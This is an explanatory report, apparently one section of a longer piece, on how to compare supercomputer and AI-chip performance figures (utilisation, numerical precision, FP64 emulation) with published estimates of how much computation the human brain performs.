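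In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), Pope, Douglas and colleagues measured model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for the largest PaLM model on 64 Google chips. When generating text, the model reached 14% MFU with a batch of 64 and 33% with a batch of 512. When processing prompts, it reached 43% with a single prompt and 76% with 512.

DeepSeek published figures from a full day of serving users in February 2025. Each group of eight GPUs generating text produced about 14,800 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, this comes to 137 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 14% of the 16-bit peak. Computing attention over earlier text could double this for conversations of the length DeepSeek reported. The GPUs that processed prompts reached about 30% of peak, excluding tokens whose results were already stored. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each GPU generating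 text must have been serving nearly 90 conversations at once.

Batching works only because all the users share the same parameters. A computer doing the work of one brain in real time would be more like a chip serving a single user. A computer running many identical copies could batch them, but if each copy changed its parameters as it learned from its own experience, the computer would have to read each set separately and would lose most of the benefit of batching.

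### How sustained figures become inflated

In 1991, David Bailey, a computer scientist at NASA, published *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results on Parallel Computers*, a guide satirizing the performance claims of the time. Much of its advice still describes real practice. Bailey recommended, for example, quoting 32-bit results without mentioning 64-bit ones and projecting results from part of a machine to the whole.

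Another of his suggestions was to report the speed of a program's inner kernel, its most intensive part, as the speed of the whole application. In XLSDFT, the fastest step reached 1.31 exaFLOP/s, or 53% of the peak of the nodes used, while the solver averaged 0.158 exaFLOP/s, or 6.4%. The solver's average covers seven rounds of about 71 seconds each, which account for only about 500 of the 1,083 seconds the silicon calculation took. If the rest of the run did little arithmetic, the average over the whole run was roughly 0.07 exaFLOP/s, or 3%. Xu and colleagues label each figure clearly, but a journalist could easily report the largest as the speed of the whole application.

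EXESS is a better example of how to report a sustained rate. Barca's team counted only the operations in matrix multiplications and divided by the running time of the whole program, so the result is a lower bound on the actual rate.

Bailey also joked about counting the operations of the parallel program instead of those of the best available method. A program's sustained rate includes every operation it performs, even those a better algorithm would avoid. The number of operations needed for FeMoco is still uncertain. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) estimated the energy of a standard FeMoco model ten months before the prize, and its authors regard their cost estimates as upper bounds because they expect algorithms to improve. *exa-dmrg* (2026) describes another method, which sustained 3.9 petaFLOP/s of useful operations on 256 GPUs.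 The winning program's rate was about 370 times higher, but the methods and machines differ, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more chemistry it got done. In a comparison with the brain, a wasteful program would make the machine's sustained rate look better without bringing the machine any closer to doing what a brain does.

A speed measured over a short run can also overstate what a long job will sustain. ACM's *Using the World's Fastest Exascale Computer* (2024) says that the record EXESS calculation covered "several" time steps. A few steps are enough to measure a program's speed, but a long job also loses time to hardware failures, saving its progress and restarting. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) models these losses with usage data from Frontier. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, but still kept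 the machine training more than 90% of the time.

Meta's figures can also be used to calculate the average MFU over the whole run. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.84 million GPU-hours, which gives an MFU of 35%, compared with the 38–43% it measured. Interruptions probably explain some of the gap, along with any GPU time spent on later stages of training. DeepSeek's figures don't allow the same check. Its total of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 it reported per trillion tokens, so the company probably calculated the total from the training speed and may have left out interruptions.

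### Typical utilisation by workload

These ranges come from measured programs, except for the single-user limit, which follows from memory bandwidth. The ranges for AI use the 16-bit peak, and the rest use the FP64 peak. For a program expected to run for weeks, the lower half of a range is usually safer.

| Workload | Typical share of peak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear equations | 51–82% | HPL on the five exascale machines |
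| Science dominated by dense matrix multiplication, heavily tuned | 49–59% | EXESS, BerkeleyGW and FeMoco |
| Well-tuned science with mixed kinds of work | 4–20% | XLSDFT; older codes measured by Leland and colleagues |
| Ordinary quantum chemistry | 0.1–10% | Barca |
| Sparse equations, limited by memory | 0.3–3% | HPCG on Fugaku and the exascale machines |
| Training large language models | 23–46% | Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3 and PaLM |
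| Language models reading prompts | 30–76% | DeepSeek's service; PaLM tests |
| Language models writing for many users at once | 14–33% | DeepSeek's service; PaLM tests |
| Language models writing for one user | Below 1% | Memory bandwidth of an H100 |

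## Adjusting for numerical precision

A single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 computers has an advertised peak of 3.6 exaFLOP/s in FP4, compared with LineShine's peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s in FP64. Nvidia gives the rack's FP64 peak as 2.4 petaFLOP/s, so matching LineShine would take 1,140 racks.

### Why shorter numbers are faster

A processor multiplies numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so the size of the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits and FP16 has 11, so an FP64 multiplication involves 2,809 one-digit products, about 23 times as many as the 121 in an FP16 multiplication. The saving on a real chip is smaller because the chip also needs circuits to handle exponents and add up the results, usually in a longer format.

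Shorter numbers also take up less memory and bandwidth. Halving the bits in each number lets the same memory deliver twice as many numbers per second, so a program limited by memory bandwidth can run about twice as fast. A program limited by arithmetic speed can gain more, because the chip may have more than twice as many of the smaller multipliers.

Matrix units widen the gap. They use each number they read in many multiplications, so they need less wiring per operation than vector units do, and designers can pack in large numbers of small multipliers. Chipmakers have done this mostly for the short formats, because AI developers buy most of the chips. Nvidia's ratings for one Rubin GPU show the result:

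| Format | Rated peak (teraFLOP/s) | Multiple of FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 | 1 |
| FP32 | 130 | 4 |
| FP16, dense | 4,000 | 120 |
| FP8, dense | 17,500 | 530 |
| FP4, dense | 35,000 | 1,060 |
| FP4, sparse | 50,000 | 1,500 |

The last row includes operations that the chip skips. In "2:4 structured sparsity", a developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights in an AI model to zero. The chip stores only the other two, along with their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. It finishes in about half the time, but the manufacturer still counts the full number of operations.

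Nvidia lists the GB200 NVL72 rack at 1,440 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 720 without it (the dense figure). Sparsity doubles the figure for this rack but raises it by only 43% for Rubin in FP4, so looking up the dense figure is safer than halving the sparse one.

Sparse ratings are unsuitable for a brain comparison. The brain's wiring is much sparser than the two-out-of-four pattern these ratings assume, since each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The connections also do not form such regular groups.

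### Decoding exaflop racks and zettaflop clusters

In October, Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a cluster of up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs with "16 zettaFLOPS of peak performance", or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Oracle did not state the numerical precision. Dividing by the number of GPUs gives 20 petaFLOP/s each, which is the sparse FP4 rating of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

heise online's *Zettascale10* identified the figure as FP4 and estimated that the cluster would reach 32 exaFLOP/s in FP64 with perfect scaling. That works out at 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the rating of the chips in a GB200 rack. But 20 petaFLOP/s also fits the newer GB300, as TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* points out, and Nvidia removed nearly all the FP64 hardware from that chip. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, lists it at 1.3 teraFLOP/s in FP64. With GB300 chips, the whole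 cluster would have an FP64 peak of about 1 exaFLOP/s, less than half of LineShine's.

Both chips are rated at 2.5 petaFLOP/s for dense FP16, so Oracle's 16 zettaFLOP/s becomes 2 zettaFLOP/s whichever chip it installs. The table restates this and similar claims using Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 rack. All rates are peaks in exaFLOP/s.

| System | Advertised (sparse FP4) | Dense FP4 | Dense FP16 | FP64 |
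|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.0029 |
| GB300 rack | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 3.6 | 2.52 | 0.29 | 0.0024 |
| Cluster of 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 2,000 | 1,400 | 160 | 1.3 |
| Zettascale10 with GB200 chips | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 32 |
| Zettascale10 with GB300 chips | 16,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

No single factor converts all of these advertised figures to a common precision. The advertised figure is 8 times the dense FP16 peak for Blackwell and 12.5 times for Rubin, and it can be between 500 and about 15,000 times the FP64 peak. If a brain performs 1 petaFLOP/s, Zettascale10 would equal 16 million brains by Oracle's figure, 2 million in dense FP16, and either 32,000 or about 1,000 in FP64. These are all peak figures, so they still need to be reduced to account for utilisation.

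### What HPL-MxP measures

HPL-MxP measures how fast a machine can solve a dense system of equations when it is allowed to do most of the work in low precision. The answer must still be accurate to FP64 standards.

1. The program generates a system Ax = b in FP64. The matrix has such large entries on its diagonal that the program can skip HPL's row exchanges.
2. It copies the matrix into a shorter format and factorises it into L and U. Nearly all the arithmetic happens here, typically with FP16 multiplications and FP32 additions.
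3. It uses L and U to find a rough solution.
4. It returns to the original FP64 matrix and calculates how far Ax is from b.
5. It uses L and U again to turn that error into a correction, adds the correction to x, and repeats steps 4 and 5 until the error is small enough.
6. It divides a fixed operation count, essentially the same as HPL's, by the total time.

Refinement works because a low-precision solver can still improve an answer if the program measures the remaining error precisely. Suppose the equation is 3x = 10 and the low-precision value of 1/3 is 0.33. The first answer is 10 × 0.33 = 3.3. Since 3 × 3.3 = 9.9, the remaining error is 0.1, and the correction is 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.033. The new answer is 3.333, and the next round gives 3.33333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the program keeps using 0.33 for 1/3.

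The corrections need very little computation. For n unknowns, factorising takes about (2/3)n^3 operations and each round of refinement about 4n^2, so with ten million unknowns a round takes less than a millionth as many operations as the factorisation. HPL-MxP programs normally use GMRES, a method that combines the corrections from several rounds to reach the answer sooner.

TOP500 published these scores in June 2026:

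| Machine | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Multiple of HPL score |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 3.6 |

The ratios mostly reflect how much of each chip its designers devoted to low-precision matrix arithmetic. AMD advertises about 981 teraFLOP/s of dense FP16 for each of El Capitan's chips, eight times the FP64 matrix rate. LineShine's processors run FP32 at twice their FP64 rate. If FP16 doubles the rate again, 16-bit arithmetic could make LineShine at most about four times faster, which is close to its ratio of 3.6.

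*ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes LineShine as a traditional 64-bit machine for simulation, with hardware support for 16-bit arithmetic but none for 8-bit. However, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (Tom's Hardware) lists INT8, an 8-bit integer format, among the formats LineShine's cores support. They could both be right if Lockwood meant only floating-point formats.

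A poor HPL score can also raise the ratio, which is part of the reason Aurora's is the highest of the four. Dividing the HPL-MxP scores by the FP64 peaks instead of the HPL scores gives 5.9 for both Aurora and El Capitan. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has the highest ratio on the list, at 24.4, because its Blackwell GPUs have over 60 times as much dense FP16 performance as FP64.

HPL-MxP is useful for a brain comparison because it measures low-precision speed across a whole machine. El Capitan's score is about 370 teraFLOP/s per chip. If the run used FP16, that is 38% of peak, within the range typical of training large AI models and well below the 64% that El Capitan reaches on HPL.

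But a score may not show the precision used to achieve it. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, reports that the test's rules didn't specify how to treat different levels of low precision. The Japanese research institute AIST ran the test on its ABCI 3.0 machine in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the machine appeared in the ranking twice, in sixth and tenth place.

### Building FP64 from smaller numbers

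HPL-MxP finds an approximate answer in low precision and then corrects it, whereas emulation uses low-precision arithmetic to calculate each FP64 matrix product directly to the required accuracy. The best-known emulation method is the Ozaki scheme.

The idea resembles multiplying long numbers in parts. A device that can multiply only two-digit numbers can calculate 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The four products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shifting each to its proper place and adding gives the exact product, 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

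To multiply two matrices, the program gives each row of the first and each column of the second its own scale, then cuts every number into pieces of about seven bits. It multiplies the matrices of pieces on the chip's 8-bit units, which can add up the products as 32-bit integers without rounding, then shifts the results and adds them in FP64. Covering 53 bits takes eight pieces per number, which makes 64 pairs to multiply, but the program can skip the 28 that affect only the last digits. The remaining 36 multiplications are faster than native FP64 if the 8-bit units are much more than 36 times as fast as the FP64 units. Ozaki Scheme II, a newer version based on remainders, needs fewer multiplications.

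According to TechBriefly (2026), Nvidia based its FP64 emulation libraries on this approach. The article quotes Nvidia's Dan Ernst as saying that the result is "still FP64" and not mixed precision. AMD has raised concerns about accuracy. The common scale is a known weakness because a very large number in a row pushes the digits of much smaller ones out of the range that the pieces cover. A program can use more pieces, but it then runs more slowly.

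As a result, a chip can have two very different 64-bit peaks, such as Rubin's 33 teraFLOP/s native and 200 emulated. A specification table on Wccftech labels the higher figure "FP64 DGEMM", the standard name for FP64 matrix multiplication. AMD projects more than 200 teraFLOP/s of native FP64 for its upcoming MI430X and advertises this as over six times Rubin's performance. The two chips would be about equal if the comparison used Rubin's emulated figure.

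Lockwood thinks TOP500's ban on the Ozaki scheme in HPL runs makes little sense now that emulation can produce equally accurate answers faster. Rubin's emulated rating adds little to a brain comparison, because it describes the same circuits as the chip's low-precision ratings. The chip could do 87 dense FP8 operations in the time of one emulated FP64 operation, so a stand-in for the brain that works well in FP8 would gain nothing from emulation.

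### Which precision a brain model needs

Biologists can estimate how finely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer et al., 2015) compared pairs of synapses between the same axon and the same dendrite in a tiny block of rat hippocampus. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference between their sizes suggests how imprecisely the cells control size. Sizes varied about 60-fold across the block but very little within pairs. With that range and precision, a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits.

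FP4 has 16 codes, slightly too few for 26 levels of synaptic strength, while FP8 has 256. The estimate of 26 levels comes from a small number of synapse pairs in one part of one animal's brain, and size is only a proxy for strength. But the estimate would have to be far too low for a synaptic weight to need even 16 bits, let alone 64.

Simulations give weaker evidence in the same direction. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a standard test model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. An earlier study replaced the varied weights in this model with the average for each group of connections, and the measured correlations between the neurons' spikes stayed the same. Reproducing those correlations therefore did not require storing a separate weight for each synapse.

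This result reflects the test more than the brain, because the model has learned nothing and its individual weights therefore store no memories that averaging could destroy. Senk and colleagues note that simulating learning requires a separate, changeable weight for each synapse.

The same model has run on systems that use different number formats. The simulation program NEST uses FP64, and one system built from reprogrammable chips used FP32. SpiNNaker, a machine designed for spiking networks, has no floating-point hardware and uses 32-bit fixed-point numbers. Its team had to shorten the time step from 1 millisecond to 0.1 milliseconds to reproduce the network's behaviour accurately, but could keep the 32-bit arithmetic. Researchers judge these runs by statistics such as firing rates because the network's activity is too irregular for spike-by-spike matching to be a reasonable test.

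These results favour low-precision ratings, as does evidence from AI models. These models are the only programs that perform a broad range of human intellectual tasks, and they do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer. Synapses are also noisy and often release no transmitter when a spike arrives, so reproducing their effects to 16 decimal digits would serve no purpose.

But the equations for a neuron's voltage can need more precision than its synaptic weights. Suppose a simple model neuron rests at −65 millivolts and is now at −66. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, its voltage should rise by 0.01 millivolts in the next step. Neighbouring FP16 numbers in this range are 0.0625 apart, so the change rounds to zero and the neuron never returns to rest. FP32 numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, which is close enough to represent the change. Storing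 the distance from rest instead of the voltage itself would make FP16 more usable, but models with many ion channels are harder to fix this way because they have several quantities that change at very different speeds.

How a program rounds also matters. Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, tested a model neuron with more complicated behaviour. In fixed-point arithmetic, rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average, gave more accurate spike times than ordinary FP32.

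Learning poses a similar problem. Neighbouring values in the usual FP8 format differ by roughly 6–12%, so a synapse that should grow by 1% would stay the same under ordinary rounding. AI developers who train in FP8 therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights. Adding up inputs needs extra bits too, since the sum of 1,000 five-bit numbers can be 15 bits long.

A spiking model that tolerates four-bit weights may still gain little from a GPU's FP4 peak. One Rubin GPU, for example, can read 19.2 terabytes per second from memory. When it multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector, using FP64 values and four-byte column numbers, memory bandwidth limits it to 3.2 teraFLOP/s, or 10% of its FP64 peak. With FP4 values, each matrix entry still needs its column number, so the data read per entry falls only from 12 bytes to 4.5, and the limit rises to 8.5 teraFLOP/s. Switching from FP64 to FP4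 therefore raises the rated peak about a thousandfold but the attainable speed less than threefold.

The right precision therefore depends on what the machine is supposed to do:

| Stand-in for the brain | Suitable rating for the machine |
|---|---|
| AI model that performs the brain's tasks | Dense FP16, or dense FP8 if similar models work well in it |
| Network of simple spiking neurons | FP32 for voltages, with shorter weights counted as a saving in memory traffic |
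| Detailed model of ion channels and branching cells | Native FP64, unless tests show that FP32 gives the same behaviour |

A comparison should state the numerical precision of the supercomputer's performance figure and the precision assumed for the brain estimate. It should never set an FP4 rating beside an FP64 score.

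## Choosing an estimate of the brain's computation

Published estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Much of this spread exists because some researchers estimated the FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, while others estimated the FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms at a chosen level of detail.

Simulating the brain can take far more computation than matching its performance on a task. Multiplying two large numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, and a simulation would have to compute their effects. A computer that only had to get the right answer would need one FLOP. The gap is probably much smaller for tasks that evolution shaped the brain to do. Carlsmith, who gives the multiplication example, considers recognising predators or food a better test of the brain's potential.

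The first kind of estimate applies to claims that a supercomputer could think as well as a person, and the second to claims that it could simulate a brain. A simulation that captured everything relevant would also perform the brain's tasks, so the computation it needs is an upper limit on what those tasks require.

### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the tasks the brain performs. He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling. He reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out processes that don't.

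Synapses usually account for the largest part of the count. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The simplest model of an event adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOP per event to cover this and other complications. The synapses therefore need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

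The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times scarcer than synapses, but a simulation typically updates every neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. The cost depends on the neuron model:

| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI models | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
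| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 10^17 |

A simple learning rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. More elaborate models give each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not overwrite old ones. These may need up to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, which leaves the overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

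He judged that the brain's other signals would not raise the total much, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. A nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide, one of the brain's slower chemical messengers. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would only about double the total.

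The weakest point of this method is that it counts operations per synaptic event. If the synapses' internal chemistry kept changing between spikes in ways that mattered, a model would have to update every synapse continually. Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

The method can also give too high an estimate by counting parts that are too small. An Nvidia V100 GPU has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s it actually performs. Counting neurons could cause a similar error, because the brain seems to use many noisy neurons to represent the same quantity. Experiments suggest that the activity of a local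 network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways.

Most earlier estimates use the same multiplication with different inputs:

- Tegmark's 10^15 FLOP/s comes from 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and one spike per second.
- In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second.
- In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16.
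- Sarpeshkar multiplied 2.4 × 10^14 synapses by five spikes per second and about 50 FLOP per spike to get 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

In 2005, Kurzweil started from about 10^16 synaptic events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites. This gave 10^19 calculations per second, which he offered as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality. Both figures are based on every connection working at close to its maximum rate all the time, so the event count is far higher than average firing rates would give.

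These estimates are not independent evidence. If counting synaptic events is the wrong approach, they are all wrong together.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The best-known example comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 what it would take to replace the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene, ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. The retina therefore does the work of:

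10^6 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light. The estimate can also be scaled up by the number of neurons or synapses instead of by weight. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these ratios gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

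More recent models of the retina give much higher estimates. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina's output cells produce in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the whole brain, that would be 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But predicting exact spikes is harder than finding edges, and nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, so Carlsmith treats them as only weak evidence that his main range is too low.

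Carlsmith also tried the method on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that speed the program uses 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guessed how much larger the program would need to be to match human recognition, and how much of the brain does the same job. In his middle case, the program is 100 times larger, uses 10^12 FLOP/s and does the job of 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His other guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

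He admits that these guesses are "very made-up", and it isn't clear that the second one, the share of the visual cortex that an image classifier replaces, has a right answer. The visual cortex also handles prediction, learning and signals related to movement, so its work may be too different from a classifier's to express one as a fraction of the other.

Kurzweil used the same method in 2005. He estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the brain from software that located sounds. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, used about 10^4 calculations per second per neuron, which gives 10^15 per second for 10^11 neurons. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler derived 10^12 FLOP/s from speech recognition and 10^13 FLOP/s from machine translation, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain.

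Language models now let an estimate start from a much broader set of abilities. At 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 20 tokens per second, which is several times as fast as people speak. The model does not control a body or keep learning from experience, and the strongest models may need far more computation. But a model could need over 600 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and still use less than 10^15 FLOP/s. This makes it harder to believe that human-level performance on written intellectual tasks requires 10^20 FLOP/s.

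### Limits set by the brain's energy use

The limit method estimates the most computation the brain's power supply could support. According to Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature (310 kelvin), this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

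An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10^21 of these operations per second. Today's designs for multiplier circuits erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 per second. At the efficiency LineShine achieves on HPL, 20 watts would support only about 10^12 FLOP/s, far below both limits.

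The main objection to estimating the brain's computation from the bits it erases is that its operations may erase far fewer bits than FLOPs do. A computation that keeps enough information to run backwards doesn't have to erase any bits, so in theory the brain could do far more computing than this method implies.

Carlsmith finds this unlikely because the brain's components use so much energy. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates at least 10^10 kT. Cells get most of their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. If each useful operation takes at least one of these molecules, about 10^20 FLOP/s should be enough. This argument is more convincing than the one from Landauer's principle, but it isn't a strict physical limit because it relies on a judgment about how the brain computes.

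### Inferring computation from communication

The communication method estimates how much the brain computes from how fast information moves around it, assuming that an efficient design balances communication and computation. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 GPU moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. Since both of the V100's rates are higher than the brain's, its 10^14 FLOP/s might also be enough to match the brain.

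Comparing memory instead gives a very different estimate. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain has the same amount of memory as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared synaptic events with the speed at which eight supercomputers searched large graphs, and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The balance between communication and arithmetic varies too much among computers for this method to be reliable. For example, using the memory bandwidth of the original Earth Simulator instead of LineShine's could change the result about 60-fold. Carlsmith did not check these estimates closely and gave them little weight.

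### Carlsmith's conclusion and the assumption behind it

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These odds are his own judgment after talking to more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he wrote that he found the arguments for estimates below the range of 10^13–10^17 more compelling than those for estimates above it.

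For all of his figures, he makes the idealising assumption that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to use every FLOP. He rules out absurd amounts of memory, such as enough to store a table of the right response to every possible input, and warns that nobody can tell from his figures alone whether a particular machine could match a brain.

For example, an Nvidia H100 has a 16-bit peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s, so one chip would roughly match a brain if only arithmetic mattered. But 10^14 synaptic weights at one byte each take up 100 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the weights would take 1,250 chips, with a combined peak of more than 10^18 FLOP/s. A more compact program might not need a separate number for every synapse, but the 10^15 estimate does not show that such a program exists.

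Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model in the table above, ran into this problem when he simulated a network whose synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's wiring at every time step.

### Simulating the brain at different levels of detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain in real time at a series of levels. Each level includes more of the brain's biology than the one before:

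| Level | What the program represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | The spikes of individual neurons and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell | 10^25 |
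| Protein complexes | The states of groups of proteins | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

LineShine's theoretical peak is above the figure for a spiking network but about 3,700 times too low for electrophysiology.

These figures are very rough. As Carlsmith noticed, the figure for a spiking network does not fit the method used in the rest of the list. With 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, it should be 10^19 FLOP per second. The method also counts an update for every synapse at every time step. Counting updates only when a spike arrives, at an average of one spike per second, would make the synapses' share a thousand times smaller, so estimates for a spiking network can differ a thousandfold even when they assume the same biology.

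Other simulation estimates start at a similar level. In 2009, a group that included IBM researchers estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain models, also gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a detailed simulation, but later estimated 4 × 10^29 for one that included molecules. NIST's "exaflop" is about the same as the lower figures, so it fits better as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the brain than of the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks.

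Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a workshop on brain emulation about how much detail an emulation would need. Most expected it to need a level of detail somewhere between a spiking neural network and the metabolome. The FLOP/s estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million. The participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

### How much detail is necessary

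Neuroscientists disagree about how much biological detail a model of the brain needs, partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with the complexity of real cells and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Because there is little evidence, the starting assumption often determines the conclusion.

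One argument for simple models comes from artificial neural networks, whose units add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the total. Designers can swap one such function for another with little loss in performance, which suggests that the exact way a neuron turns inputs into spikes may not be crucial either. Simple models also predict real neurons fairly well. In one review, they predicted 60–82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

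Dendrites are the main reason to suspect that simple models miss something. They can produce their own spikes, and in one study of live animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, warns that the successes of simple models may be a biased sample, because researchers have not yet managed to model the harder cases. Fairly simple models reproduce the rhythms of a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, but Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, says most of these models cannot reproduce its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another.

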